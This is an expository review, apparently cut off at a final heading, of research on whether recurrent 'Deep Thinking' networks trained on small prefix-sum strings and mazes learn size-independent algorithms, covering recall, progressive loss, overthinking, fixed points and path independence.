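# Do neural networks that solve larger problems than they were trained on learn an algorithm?

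## The question and the two test problems

An algorithm is a fixed set of steps that solves every problem of some kind, whatever its size. The long addition taught in school, for example, works on numbers of three digits or three thousand, though longer numbers take more steps. A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A computer adjusts these until the function gives the right answers to a set of solved examples, without anyone writing down the steps for solving them. A network trained this way usually does well on new problems that resemble its examples, but there is no general reason to expect it to do well on problems several times larger.

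Some networks do better than that. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained networks on short bit strings and small mazes, then ran the same networks for more steps on somewhat larger problems. The networks solved most of them. In *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022) extended this size extrapolation (solving problems larger than any seen in training) to mazes more than twenty times as wide as the training ones.

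A network that solves larger problems than it was trained on may have learned a procedure that works at any size, or it may have fitted patterns that hold in small problems and also in somewhat larger ones. Testing it on ever larger problems is a weak way to tell which, because a pattern that holds up to a large enough size will pass every test researchers can run in practice. Researchers have differed in how much they claim. Schwarzschild and colleagues wrote that their results posed a question more than they answered one, while Bansal and colleagues wrote that a network trained on small mazes "autonomously synthesizes a scalable algorithm".

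### Weights, examples and filters

The adjustable numbers are the network's weights, which it applies in layers. In the notation of *Deep Thinking Systems* (Schwarzschild, 2023), a typical layer takes a list of numbers x and computes σ(Ax + b), where A and b hold the weights and σ replaces every negative number with zero. The next layer does the same to the result, using its own weights. The number of layers is the network's depth.

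Training sets the weights. For each bit or pixel of an answer, the networks discussed here output a probability for each of the two possible labels. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right label, averaged over all the bits or pixels. It is almost 0 when the network gives the right labels with confidence, and 0.69 when it gives both labels equal probability. The computer shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this with other examples many thousands of times. The weights do not change after training.

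The training distribution is the kinds of problem that supply the training examples and how often each occurs. If the examples are random 32-bit strings, every 32-bit string is equally likely to appear and a 40-bit string never appears. The usual guarantees of learning theory cover only test problems drawn from the training distribution. Price, Zaremba and Sutskever (2016) pointed out in *Extensions and Limitations of the Neural GPU* that nobody had a formal reason to expect success to carry over to much longer inputs, even in cases where it plainly did.

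An ordinary layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output numbers, so it accepts inputs of only one size. A convolutional layer accepts inputs of any size because it applies the same small filter, a set of weights covering a cell and its immediate neighbours, at every position. The filter spans three cells on a string of bits and 3×3 pixels on an image. At the edges, the layer fills in zeros for the missing neighbours. Each layer keeps several numbers at every cell (120 in the 2021 prefix-sum networks), which leaves room for intermediate results beside the original bit.

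The number of weights now depends on the filter, not on the length of the string. A network trained on 32 bits can therefore take in 512 bits and output 512 bits without any change, but that output may be wrong.

### Prefix sums, and why depth runs out

The simpler of the two test problems is the prefix sum modulo 2. The input is a string of bits, and the i-th bit of the output records whether the first i input bits contain an odd number of ones:

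y_i = (x_1 + x_2 + … + x_i) mod 2.

Here is the calculation for the string 10101011.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ones so far | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Output bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The last output bit is the parity of the whole string, here 1 because the string has five ones. A programmer would solve the problem with a short loop that reads the string and flips its current answer at every 1. Schwarzschild's stated reason for choosing the task is that a few short examples are enough to describe it and the loop works at any length.

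*Datasets for Studying Generalization from Easy to Hard Examples* (Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues, 2021) provides 10,000 different random strings for each length, from 16 to 512 bits, with each bit a fair coin flip. The main experiments train on the 32-bit set. It contains roughly one in 430,000 of the about 4.3 billion possible 32-bit strings, so memorizing the answers would not help with new strings, even of the same length. The task also requires exact calculation, because flipping one input bit flips every output bit from that position to the end. On random strings, a calculation that misses a single bit therefore does no better than chance on all the output bits after it.

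That property sets a hard limit on networks built from local filters. After one layer with a three-cell filter, each cell depends on itself and one neighbour to either side. After two layers it depends on two cells to either side, and after L layers, on L cells to either side. This distance is the network's reach (technically, its receptive field). If a string has n bits and n − 1 is greater than L, the first input bit is too far away to affect the last output bit. Flipping the first bit then leaves the network's last output bit unchanged but changes the correct one, so the network gets at least one of the two strings wrong. All n-bit strings can be paired this way, so no choice of weights lets the network get more than half of them completely right. Avoiding this limit on 512-bit strings takes at least 511 layers, and a network of any fixed depth is subject to the same limit on sufficiently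 long strings.

Spacing out the cells that a filter covers extends the network's reach. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a network with such dilated filters could fit N-bit strings using fewer than N layers, which is impossible with ordinary three-cell filters. But a fixed number of dilated layers still has a fixed reach.

A recurrent network has no fixed limit on its reach, because it can apply one group of layers, the recurrent block, repeatedly with the same weights. Each application is called an iteration. In the 2021 design, the block has four layers, with one layer before it and three after, so ten iterations make 44 layers. Each further iteration extends the reach by four cells on each side without adding weights. By this count, a 512-bit string needs at least 127 iterations. Enough reach is necessary but does not guarantee a correct answer. Ordinary networks with more layers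 than 44-bit strings require still failed on most of them.

### Mazes

The second problem is to find the way through a maze. *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) introduced the task with 60,000 mazes in each of three sizes. The later experiments keep its basic form, with 50,000 training mazes, all 9×9.

The maze's size counts walls as well as open squares. A program builds the maze by randomised depth-first search, beginning with a 5×5 grid of points and a wall between every two neighbours. It starts at one point, picks a random unvisited neighbour, opens the wall between them and moves there. When a point has no unvisited neighbour left, the program goes back to the last point that has one, and it stops after visiting all 25. Because it only opens walls into unvisited points, it never creates a loop. The maze is therefore a tree maze,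 in which exactly one path joins any two points.

To draw the maze, the program gives one cell to each point and one to each possible passage between neighbouring points, so a side with five points and four passages is nine cells long. Open cells are white and walls are black, and a red and a green square mark the two ends of the route. Each cell is 2×2 pixels, and a black border three pixels wide brings the image to 24×24 pixels. The label is a second image of the same size, with a 1 at every pixel on the route and a 0 everywhere else.

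A network could come to depend on either of two features of these mazes without losing accuracy on larger mazes of the same kind, because the larger mazes share both. First, each maze has only one path between its two ends, so "the shortest path", "the only path" and "whatever remains after closing off the dead ends" have the same label in all 50,000 examples, and nothing in the training data favours one description over the others. Second, the start is always at a dead end, with exactly one open neighbour. Schwarzschild and colleagues mention only that the program picks the two ends at random. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) report the constraint on the start in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, a retest of the maze networks published at the AAAI conference in 2026.

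### What counts as a right answer

In both tasks, an output counts as correct only if every bit of the string or every pixel of the maze is correct. For mazes, Knutson and colleagues instead require a valid path of minimal length, but the two rules are equivalent on a tree maze.

Exact scoring gets harsher as problems grow. A network that got each bit right 99 percent of the time, with independent errors, would solve 72 percent of 32-bit strings but only about 0.6 percent of 512-bit strings. A low score on large problems can therefore mean either that a procedure has broken down or that the network makes errors at a low, constant rate. On the largest mazes that Bansal and colleagues scored in bulk, which were 201×201, their networks solved 74 of 100. Of the 26 failures, 20 had a single wrong pixel out of 166,464, and none had more than seven. Exact scoring still seems right for judging whether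 a network has learned an algorithm, because a correct procedure does not make errors more often on larger problems.

A good score can mislead too, as earlier work in the field shows. In *Neural Turing Machines*, Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014) gave a network a separate memory that it could read and write, and trained it to copy sequences of up to 20 items. It copied sequences of 120 with few mistakes, and from its use of the memory they wrote out a short program that they believed it was following. Neural Turing Machines have since gone almost entirely out of use, according to The Gradient's *Neural algorithmic reasoning*. In *Neural GPUs Learn Algorithms*, Kaiser and Sutskever (2015) built a network closer to the ones discussed here, which applied the same convolutional filters n times to an input of length n. They trained networks to add and multiply binary numbers of up to 20 bits.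 The best made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 2,000 bits, but only a few of the 729 networks trained for each result generalized that far. The next year, Price and colleagues tried sums chosen for their structure. Their own trained networks got over 99 percent of long random additions right but typically failed when a carry had to travel more than about 20 places. A carry of 20 places turns up about once in a million in random binary numbers, so random tests had no realistic chance of exposing the fault.

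### Answers without steps, and two kinds of reuse

The prefix-sum and maze networks learn "end-to-end", from problems and final answers without any intermediate steps. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković, Badia and colleagues, 2022), by contrast, provides the successive states of each textbook algorithm, called hints, and networks are trained to reproduce the hints as well as the answer.

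Training with hints does not guarantee that a network follows the algorithm's steps either. *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort* (Mylonas and Spyropoulos, 2026) found that the benchmark's standard network made little use of the hints for insertion sort. For half of 64 test sequences, its internal state already held the sorted order by step 4, although the real algorithm needs at least 14 steps. *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough* (Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi, 2026) studied networks trained on a search that spreads through a graph one link at a time. Six of the 23 networks trained in the usual way reproduced every training hint, but on deep and densely connected graphs they still marked points as reached before the search could have got there. End-to-end training constrains the steps even less, because different steps can lead to the same right answer.

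"Reusable" can mean two things. A network may reuse one step across sizes, applying the same block ten times to a short string and two hundred times to a long one. Or it may reuse a whole procedure across tasks, as a programmer calls a sorting routine from inside a larger program. The Gradient counts this second ability among the main attractions of classical algorithms, and Graves and colleagues hoped for it when they imagined a network running a loop around any subroutine it had already learned. Work with hints has made some progress towards it. *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (Rodionov and Prokhorenkova, 2023) notes that, in such work, a single network can serve several algorithms and use the same subroutines for each. The networks for prefix sums and mazes are separate, with one-dimensional filters in the first and two-dimensional filters in the second,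 and each does a single task. Their success on larger inputs is therefore evidence about whether a network can reuse a step across sizes, but not about whether it can reuse a procedure on a new task.

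## A network that repeats one step: design, training and results on larger inputs

The recurrent networks for prefix sums and mazes consist of three functions. Bansal and colleagues write the whole network as

f(x; m) = h(r^m(p(x))),

where x is the problem, m is the number of iterations, and r^m means r applied m times in a row. They call a network of this form a Deep Thinking network, or DT network.

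### The three functions

The computer applies p, a convolutional layer, once at the start. This layer turns the input at each cell (one number for a bit, three colour values for a pixel) into a longer list of numbers, whose length is the network's width. In 2022 the width was 400 for prefix sums and 128 for mazes. The lists at all the cells together form the internal state, which serves as working memory.

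The function r is the recurrent block, which has four convolutional layers. Skip connections add the input of each of the two pairs of layers to that pair's output, so the layers only have to compute a change to the state. The new state has the same shape as the old one, so the network can apply r to it again.

The last function, h, has three convolutional layers that reduce the list at each cell to two scores, s₀ and s₁, one for each label. The probability of label 1 is e^s₁ / (e^s₀ + e^s₁), and the network's answer at that cell is the label with the higher score. Because h does not feed back into the block, researchers can apply it after any iteration to see the network's answer at that point.

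The researcher chooses the number of steps, m, and can change it after training. The formula does not tie m to the size of x, whereas the Neural GPU of Kaiser and Sutskever always ran for as many steps as its input had symbols.

Training uses a fixed m. The computer runs all m iterations, measures the loss, and works backwards to compute the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Since every iteration uses the same weights, a weight's entry in the gradient is the sum of its effects at all m iterations. A change that helps at the third iteration but hurts at the seventh may therefore not lower the loss. Schwarzschild and colleagues argue that this pushes training towards a step that makes progress each time it runs.

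### Results from 2021

Schwarzschild and colleagues compared these networks with feed-forward networks, which have the same layers but separate weights for every block. After training on 32-bit strings, both kinds solved more than 99 percent of new 32-bit strings.

On 40-bit strings, both the recurrent and the feed-forward networks did badly when the recurrent networks ran for no more iterations than in training. The recurrent networks solved 31 percent and the feed-forward networks 25 percent with 44 layers, and 35 and 23 percent with 48 layers. So sharing the weights helped only a little at equal depth.

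The large gain came from running the recurrent networks for a few more iterations than in training, which let them solve more than 90 percent of the longer strings. A feed-forward network cannot be extended this way because it has no trained weights for extra layers. The closest alternative is to train a deeper one from the start, which Schwarzschild and colleagues also did. Their feed-forward networks with 132, 264 and 528 layers all fitted the 32-bit training strings, but the best of them solved only 53 percent of 40-bit strings and 27 percent of 44-bit strings, and the deepest networks did not achieve either score.

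Longer runs also let each output cell depend on more distant input cells, but this greater reach does not fully explain the recurrent networks' accuracy. A recurrent network that runs for 16 iterations has 68 layers, and its output cells depend on exactly the same input cells as those of a 68-layer feed-forward network. The recurrent networks were still far more accurate, so something else about the repeated step must account for the difference. This comparison does not show that the step belongs to an algorithm, since a step could work well on 44 bits and fail on 500.

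The maze results followed the same pattern, but with lower accuracy. The networks were trained on 9×9 mazes and tested on 13×13 mazes. At 44 layers, recurrent networks solved 30 percent and feed-forward networks 23 percent. Recurrent networks trained with 20 iterations solved about half of the larger mazes when run for 20 iterations, and more than 70 percent when run for 25. Dilated filters widened the gap between the two types of network. With these filters and 36 layers, recurrent networks solved 51 percent and feed-forward networks 27 percent.

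Shorter inputs can also take fewer iterations. Networks trained to solve 44-bit strings in ten iterations solved every 16-bit test string after four. At least three are needed for information to travel across a string of that length.

### Overthinking

In these tests, Schwarzschild and colleagues took the output from the iteration at which the network gave its labels the highest probability, rather than from an iteration fixed in advance. The choice of iteration mattered because more iterations did not always help. For one maze shown in their paper, the output was correct for two iterations, and then a few pixels flipped.

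Bansal and colleagues use the term overthinking for when a network reaches a correct answer and then loses it by running for too many iterations. Networks trained on 32-bit strings lost correct answers even on 24-bit strings, which they had solved in fewer iterations than they used in training. A good stopping rule can hide this fault on problems slightly larger than those in training, but not on much larger ones, because the network has to run for hundreds of iterations before it could have the answer, and by then its state may have degenerated. The 2021 design solved none of the 512-bit strings.

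Overthinking also matters to whether a network has learned an algorithm, because a procedure that works at any size must stay correct for as many steps as that size requires. If a network's step works for 40 iterations and then destroys its results, the network can solve only problems that need 40 iterations or fewer.

Bansal and colleagues made two changes to the design, each aimed at a different possible cause.

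### Recall

In the formula above, the problem x enters the network once, through p. From then on, the state has to hold both the partial answer and any information about the problem that later iterations need. Training is imperfect, so each iteration may distort the state a little. If one input bit disappears from the state at iteration 50, no later iteration can restore it.

Recall removes this danger by giving the block the original problem again at every iteration. At each cell, the computer joins the input numbers to the list that the state holds there. Writing φ for the state, the block now receives [φ, x] where it used to receive φ, and the update becomes

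φ_new = r([φ, x]).

The joined list is slightly longer than the old one, so an extra convolutional layer brings it back to the normal width. Each iteration now has five layers and extends the reach by five cells on each side. Bansal and colleagues call a network with this change DT-Recall. They attribute its advantage to the repeated input rather than the added weights, because making DT networks deeper and wider had helped much less in earlier experiments.

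### Progressive loss

The second possible cause is a dependence on the iteration number. The weights are the same at every iteration, but the state can still carry a count, for instance in a number that grows by a fixed amount each time. A network trained to give its answer after exactly 30 iterations could therefore behave differently at iteration 5 and iteration 25. It would have learned what to do at each of those 30 iterations, but not at iteration 200.

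The progressive loss is a training objective meant to prevent this. For each batch of examples, the computer goes through these steps:

1. It draws a random whole number n from 0 to m − 1, and then a random whole number k from 1 to m − n.
2. It runs n iterations and keeps the resulting state, but no record of how the weights produced it.
3. It runs k more iterations from that state and measures the loss of the answer, L_prog. The gradient of this loss covers only these k iterations.
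4. It runs the network again from the beginning for all m iterations and measures the ordinary loss, L_max.
5. It adjusts the weights to lower the mixture L = (1 − α)·L_max + α·L_prog.

With m = 30, n averages 14.5 and k averages 8.25. A typical batch therefore starts from a half-finished answer and trains the block to improve it within a few iterations. The starting point varies from batch to batch, and the network has to answer after a different number of iterations each time, so a count of iterations carried in the state becomes much less useful. The half-finished answers also contain the network's own errors, so the block gets practice in correcting them.

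The weight α ranges from 0, where training uses only the ordinary loss, to 1, where it uses only the progressive loss. Bansal and colleagues tried a few values for each task and kept the best: 1 for prefix sums, 0.5 for chess and 0.01 for mazes, where the ordinary loss therefore gets 99 percent of the weight. No theory predicts these values.

### Results from 2022

Bansal and colleagues trained networks on 32-bit strings and 9×9 mazes with m = 30, and tested each change separately and both together. Each figure below is the average percentage of problems solved at the iteration where that average was highest. The figures for the larger problems include the margins they reported.

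| Network | 48 bits | 512 bits | 13×13 mazes | 59×59 mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 27.2 | 0 | 38.2 | 0 |
| DT | 94.6 | 0 | 85.6 | 0 |
| DT, progressive loss | 97.7 | 11.3 ± 6.9 | 86.1 | 0 |
| DT-Recall | 99.97 | 96.2 ± 3.7 | 99.94 | 82.7 ± 15.1 |
| DT-Recall, progressive loss | 99.96 | 97.1 ± 1.9 | 99.88 | 97.3 ± 0.7 |

Recall accounts for most of the improvement. Without it, no network solved a single 59×59 maze, whichever loss was used in training. This benefit is hard to see on 48-bit strings, because the old design already solved 95 percent of them. Bansal and colleagues also let the old networks stop at their most confident iteration, an advantage the networks with recall did not have. With recall, accuracy on 13×13 mazes stayed level as the iterations continued. To test whether the repeated step settles on an answer, the researchers added noise to the state or replaced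 it with the state from another maze, and the networks with recall recovered in both cases.

On prefix sums, the progressive loss changed the speed more than the accuracy. DT-Recall networks scored highest on 512-bit strings after 466 iterations without it and after 237 with it. A network that spread its work evenly over the 30 iterations used in training on 32-bit strings would be expected to need 480 for 512 bits, which is close to the 466 observed without the progressive loss. The progressive loss removes the reason to use all 30 iterations, because training often measures the answer earlier. Even the faster networks took more than twice the 102 iterations needed for their reach to cover the string.

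On large mazes, the network needs many more iterations than it takes for information to cross the image. A 33×33 maze makes an image 72 pixels wide, and after 14 iterations every output pixel can depend on every input pixel. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, ran one of the maze networks that Bansal and colleagues had released. At iteration 120 it had solved 19 of 32 mazes of this size, and the number was still rising. Most of the iterations must therefore go into some kind of calculation. The same network solved all 32 of the 9×9 test mazes by iteration 25 and still had them all right at iteration 120, four times as many iterations as it ran in training.

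Bansal and colleagues also tested their networks on much larger mazes. The networks solved 74 percent of the 201×201 mazes, and the one printed in the paper took 2,000 iterations. The paper also shows one solved 801×801 maze. They report 20,000 iterations for it in the text and 10,000 in the caption, but give the depth as 100,004 layers in both. With five layers per iteration, plus the four layers in p and h, that depth corresponds to 20,000 iterations. One maze cannot give a success rate, but it shows that the state can remain usable over a run more than 600 times as long as any in training.

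### Which part of the progressive loss helps

The evidence for the progressive loss is less clear than the evidence for recall. On 59×59 mazes, it raised average accuracy from 82.7 to 97.3 percent, but the margin of 15.1 on the lower figure suggests that the runs differed widely. If the margins are standard errors, as they were in the 2021 paper, a single failed run could explain the whole difference, with the other runs without the progressive loss averaging 97.9 percent. The progressive loss would then make failed runs less likely without improving the accuracy of successful runs.

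The progressive loss also changes two things at once. It varies the number of iterations after which training measures the answer, and it stops the gradient from reaching the first n iterations. Bansal and colleagues partly separated these changes by training networks with n fixed at 0, so that the gradient covered every iteration but training still stopped after a random number of them. These networks solved 90.3 percent (± 6.0) of 512-bit strings, against 97.1 percent with a random n. However, the margins overlap, and Bansal and colleagues call the experiment preliminary.

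Zhou and colleagues made a closer comparison in a different kind of network, a looped transformer, which repeats one block of the design behind today's language models. Each network had to follow a small machine that moves between a few states according to a table, once per input symbol. They trained three networks with an adapted progressive loss, which shortens the gradient, and three with the same random stopping points but the full gradient. With the full gradient, all three learned to process 32 symbols in 32 loops and still got 97.9 percent of final answers right after 64 loops. With the shortened gradient, two of the three never got above 60 percent, and the third fell from 100 percent to 27 percent by loop 96.

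In that setting, stopping at random points helped, and cutting the gradient short was harmful. The result does not overturn the one from 2022, because the task and the network are both different, but it weakens the original explanation that practice at starting from a half-finished answer was important. Stopping at random points may have been enough for the mazes and strings.

### Chess puzzles

Both papers also include chess puzzles, in which the network has to mark the square of the piece to move and its destination. The networks were trained on 600,000 puzzles that human players had found easy and tested on harder ones. Every board is 8×8, so this tests extrapolation to harder problems rather than larger ones. On the next 100,000 puzzles in order of difficulty, recall and the progressive loss together raised accuracy only slightly, from 78.8 percent for the original DT networks to 82.7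 percent. Either change alone brought almost as much, but only the networks with both kept their accuracy when run for many iterations. On still harder puzzles, all versions reached what Bansal and colleagues describe as an apparent ceiling, whose cause they left open. Schwarzschild and colleagues had already warned that a puzzle's rating, which comes from human attempts, may be a poor measure of how much computation the puzzle takes. If so, running more iterations would not be the way to solve the puzzles rated harder.

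### How often training succeeds

The averages in the table exclude runs that Bansal and colleagues dropped for ending with less than 99 percent accuracy on their own training examples. This rule removed 6 of 20 prefix-sum networks trained with the progressive loss but no recall, and none of the prefix-sum networks with recall. It also removed one in five of the maze networks with recall and about half of the chess networks. For prefix sums, the 2021 paper kept only networks with 100 percent training accuracy.

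This filter seems fair for judging what a successfully trained network can do. It uses only the training examples, so anyone training a network could apply it without seeing a larger problem. But the averages overstate how often the method produces such a network, so 97.3 percent is not the result to expect from a single training run on mazes.

High training accuracy doesn't guarantee success on large problems either. At a reviewer's suggestion, Bansal and colleagues tried a loss that measures the answer at each iteration and gives later iterations more weight, to penalize long run times. The resulting prefix-sum networks solved 72 percent of 512-bit strings. The maze networks had more than 99 percent training accuracy and solved 93.8 percent of 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 mazes. Testing only up to 33×33, nearly four times the width of the training mazes, would have suggested that these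 networks had learned to solve mazes of any size. They are the clearest case in the 2022 experiments of networks that succeed well beyond the training size and then fail on still larger problems.

The width of the network also makes a large difference. *Rethinking Deep Thinking* (Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare, 2024) trained 30 DT-Recall networks on prefix sums with a width of 32 instead of 400. Only two of the 30 solved more than 90 percent of 512-bit strings. The original 2022 networks were much wider and used a different α, so this result does not contradict the earlier ones, but it shows that success depends on choices unrelated to the problem.

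Bear and colleagues trace the trouble to growth in the state. They measured the largest factor by which each layer in the block can stretch its input, and found that it was usually greater than 1. Some growth does little harm over a training run of 30 iterations, but it compounds over hundreds. A state that grew by 5 percent per iteration would be about 40 billion times as large after 500 iterations. Eventually the numbers can become too large for the computer to represent. This failure would not show up on problems of the training size, because they never need so many iterations.

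To fix this, they rescaled the weights in the block so that each iteration brings any two states closer together. The state then cannot grow without limit and must approach a single end state for each problem. They also made smaller changes, such as replacing the function that sets negative numbers to zero with a smoother one. Of 30 networks trained this way at width 32, 28 solved more than 90 percent of 512-bit strings. So narrow networks can represent a rule that works on long strings, but the usual training mostly fails to find it or finds an unstable version.

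The remedy did not work as well for the original maze task. When Bear and colleagues trained their networks on 9×9 mazes, the networks often learned what they call trivial solutions, which failed on larger mazes. The researchers instead trained on 17×17 mazes and tested on 33×33. Small mazes evidently allow shortcuts that larger ones rule out, and a network's design may affect whether it learns one. On chess, their networks reached about the same limit as the 2022 networks.

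McLeish and Tran-Thanh (2023) repeated the 2022 experiments in *[Re] End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, published in ReScience C, a journal for replications. The work took 982 hours of computing on graphics processors. Their accuracy results agreed with the original ones. They had to write new code for the tests that disturb a network while it runs, because the original code was not public, and those results differed enough that they added their own analysis. For the accuracy experiments they used the code that Bansal and colleagues had released, so the replication confirms that the published method gives the published scores, but not that the method would work in a new implementation or with other settings.

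### Outputs of a different size

A DT network outputs one label per input cell. This suits prefix sums and mazes, but not tasks such as choosing the next move, where the answer has the same form whatever the size of the image. *NeuralThink* (Esteves, Vasco and Melo, 2024) extended the design to such tasks.

Their network also repeats one block and feeds in the original problem at every iteration. The block is a convolutional LSTM, which computes gates at each cell. These are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old state to keep and how much new information to add. For tasks with a small output, a last layer takes the largest value of each feature across the whole image, which gives a list of the same length for any image size. Training on these tasks starts with small images and gradually moves to somewhat larger ones.

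In one task, the network sees a maze and has to say whether the first step towards the goal is up, down, left or right. After training on images 5 to 13 pixels wide, NeuralThink chose correctly in every test maze on images 121 pixels wide. A DT-Recall network adapted to have the same kind of last layer was right 64 percent of the time, and random guessing was right 29 percent of the time. In another task, the network steers an agent that has to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal, so one wrong move can spoil all the later ones. The score is close to 100 for an agent that reaches the goal quickly and 0 for one that never reaches it. On images 128 pixels wide, NeuralThink averaged 98 and the adapted DT-Recall network averaged 25.

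Esteves and colleagues also trained both designs on the original tasks, ten times each from different random starting weights. On 512-bit strings the 2022 design did at least as well as originally reported, averaging essentially 100 percent. On 59×59 mazes it averaged 91 percent with the progressive loss and 87 percent without, and the spread between runs was about 28 points in both cases. Nine nearly perfect runs and one failed run would give the figures for the version with the progressive loss. With a spread that large, the four-point difference is no evidence that the progressive loss helps on mazes.

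The same experiments included a version of the task with thinner walls. Judging by the image sizes, these are the same 9×9 and 59×59 mazes drawn with one pixel per cell instead of two. Networks of the 2022 design, trained from scratch on the thin-walled mazes, solved only 43 percent of the larger ones on average, with a spread of 38 points. A procedure for solving mazes need not depend on wall thickness, but training evidently does. The result is therefore better evidence of how hard the procedure is to find than of what a successful network has learned.

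NeuralThink solved all the 59×59 mazes in all ten runs and 99.97 percent of the thin-walled ones. It also kept its answers when it ran for many steps. It was trained without the progressive loss, which needs two passes through the network for each batch and a new search for α on each task. The progressive loss is therefore not necessary for size extrapolation or for avoiding overthinking. NeuralThink and the successful networks of 2022 all have repeated access to the problem, and no network without that access has solved a 59×59 maze in these experiments.

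## Whether the repeated step settles on an answer

A network that loses the correct answer when it runs for too long needs a stopping rule, because the right number of iterations varies by problem and whoever runs the network does not know the answer in advance. If the network keeps its answer once it has found it, it can run for any sufficiently large number of iterations without a stopping rule.

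The network's answer can stop changing while its internal state keeps changing, because the answer is the higher-scoring label at each cell and many different states give the same labels. A fixed point is a state that another iteration leaves unchanged, which for a network with recall means φ = r([φ, x]). Once the state reaches a fixed point, the answer stays the same too. Researchers track changes in the state with the residual, which is the distance between the states before and after an iteration and is zero only at a fixed point.

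### Disturbing the state

Bansal and colleagues suspected that DT-Recall networks keep their answers because their states approach fixed points. To test this, they disturbed networks solving 13×13 mazes in three separate tests. They added random noise to the state after the first iteration, set the whole state to zero, or replaced the state with one that the network had reached after 50 iterations on a different maze. The table gives the highest percentage of mazes solved and, in brackets, the average number of iterations to a solution.

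| Network | Undisturbed | Noise | Zeros | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT | 87 (27.7) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DT, progressive loss | 95 (16.9) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DT-Recall | 100 (23.5) | 100 (35.7) | 96 (35.0) | 97 (33.9) |
| DT-Recall, progressive loss | 100 (22.1) | 100 (25.1) | 100 (22.5) | 100 (28.8) |

Two of the three failures of the networks without recall were unavoidable, because swapping or resetting the state removes everything these networks have kept of the maze. The noise test is better evidence of what training produced, because the noisy state could still have held information about the maze. The networks without recall solved no mazes in that test.

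For the networks with recall, the swap is the most demanding test, because the new state already holds a finished answer to the wrong maze. The networks replaced that answer with the right route in about 30 iterations, so the repeated step does not simply preserve whatever answer is in the state. The reset shows that the starting state is not essential, because the networks can rebuild the answer from the problem supplied by recall. In their main text, Bansal and colleagues put the reset after 50 iterations, when the network had already solved the maze, but in their appendix they put it at the first iteration.

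They also changed the problem during a run. After 50 iterations on a 48-bit string, they flipped one input bit, and the networks with recall corrected their output. Flips near the start of the string took longest to correct, and the time fell linearly as the flipped bit moved toward the end. A flip near the start changes almost the whole output, so we would expect this pattern if the correction spreads along the string at a steady speed. In a similar test on mazes, they moved the end of the route two steps closer to the start, and the networks with recall adjusted within a few iterations. The results of these disturbance tests are less certain than the accuracy figures, because McLeish and Tran-Thanh got somewhat different results when they replicated the tests.

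Bansal and colleagues found that the residual shrank as the networks with recall kept running, even when the input was random noise instead of a maze, but grew explosively in the networks without recall. They concluded that their networks converge to fixed points and therefore need no stopping rule. But a shrinking residual can level off above zero, and only much longer runs can rule that out.

### Path independence

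Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, proposed a different condition for success. They studied equilibrium models, networks whose output is by definition read from a fixed point of the repeated step. A solver searches for that fixed point. The simplest solver applies the step repeatedly. Broyden's method treats φ = r([φ, x]) as an equation and uses earlier attempts to estimate where the residual will be zero. It can reach fixed points that plain repetition would move away from.

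A network is path independent on a problem if it ends in the same long-run behaviour whatever state it starts from. For example, the rule "add 1, then halve" is path independent because repeating it approaches 1 from any starting number. The rule "add 1" is not, because the result depends on the starting number and on how many times the rule runs. The shared long-run behaviour can be a fixed point, such as 1 in the first example, or a limit cycle, which is a set of states that the network keeps passing through in turn.

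Anil and colleagues hypothesised that, among networks that fit the training problems, the path-independent ones gain more accuracy from extra iterations. They compared this to finding the lowest point of a bowl by repeatedly stepping downhill, where extra steps help and the starting point does not matter. A weather simulation, by contrast, depends on its starting point, and running it for longer does not improve the forecast for a given day.

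Path independence gives another reason for recall. Without recall, only the starting state depends on the problem, so a network must be path dependent to fit its training examples.

To measure path independence, they used a swap test much like the one on DT-Recall:

1. Run the network on two problems, x₁ and x₂, from a state of all zeros, and keep the end states z₁ and z₂.
2. Run it on x₁ again, this time starting from z₂, and on x₂ starting from z₁.
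3. Compare the new end state for each problem with the old one, using the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if they point in the same direction.

The Asymptotic Alignment score is the average over many problems. A network could score high only because the test missed starting states that lead to a different result, so Anil and colleagues also used an optimiser to search for such states. On 13×13 mazes, the search lowered one network's score from 0.32 to 0.09 and its accuracy from 87 percent to 0. It did not change another network's score of 1.00 or its accuracy of 100 percent. The results on 64-bit prefix sums were similar. The search could have missed a bad starting state, but the score seems to separate the two kinds of network.

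Path-independence scores and accuracy rose and fell together across networks that differed in depth, learning rate and solver, as long as the networks ran for enough iterations. This held on prefix sums of up to 256 bits and on mazes of 13×13 and 25×25. The correlation alone does not show that path independence causes the accuracy. When an otherwise path-independent network had a low score on a particular string, the solver had almost always diverged, meaning that the state never settled. Divergence produces both a low score and a wrong answer, so it may explain part of the correlation.

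Anil and colleagues therefore tried to change path independence directly by retraining 12 prefix-sum networks in three ways. Starting half of the training examples from random noise instead of zeros raised the scores and the accuracy, as did varying the number of iterations at random. Penalizing the networks when different starting states led to similar end states lowered both. Some of the networks trained from mixed starting states used only six iterations in training. They did badly when run for six iterations, but with many more they solved all the strings of the training length and nearly all the 64-bit ones.

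These experiments make a causal link more plausible, but each change affects more than path independence. Random starting states and random stopping points also train the network on a wider range of states, and the penalty conflicts with the ordinary training objective, which rewards the same answer from every start. The experiments do show that a network can settle and succeed in longer runs without having settled during training.

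### Cycles instead of fixed points

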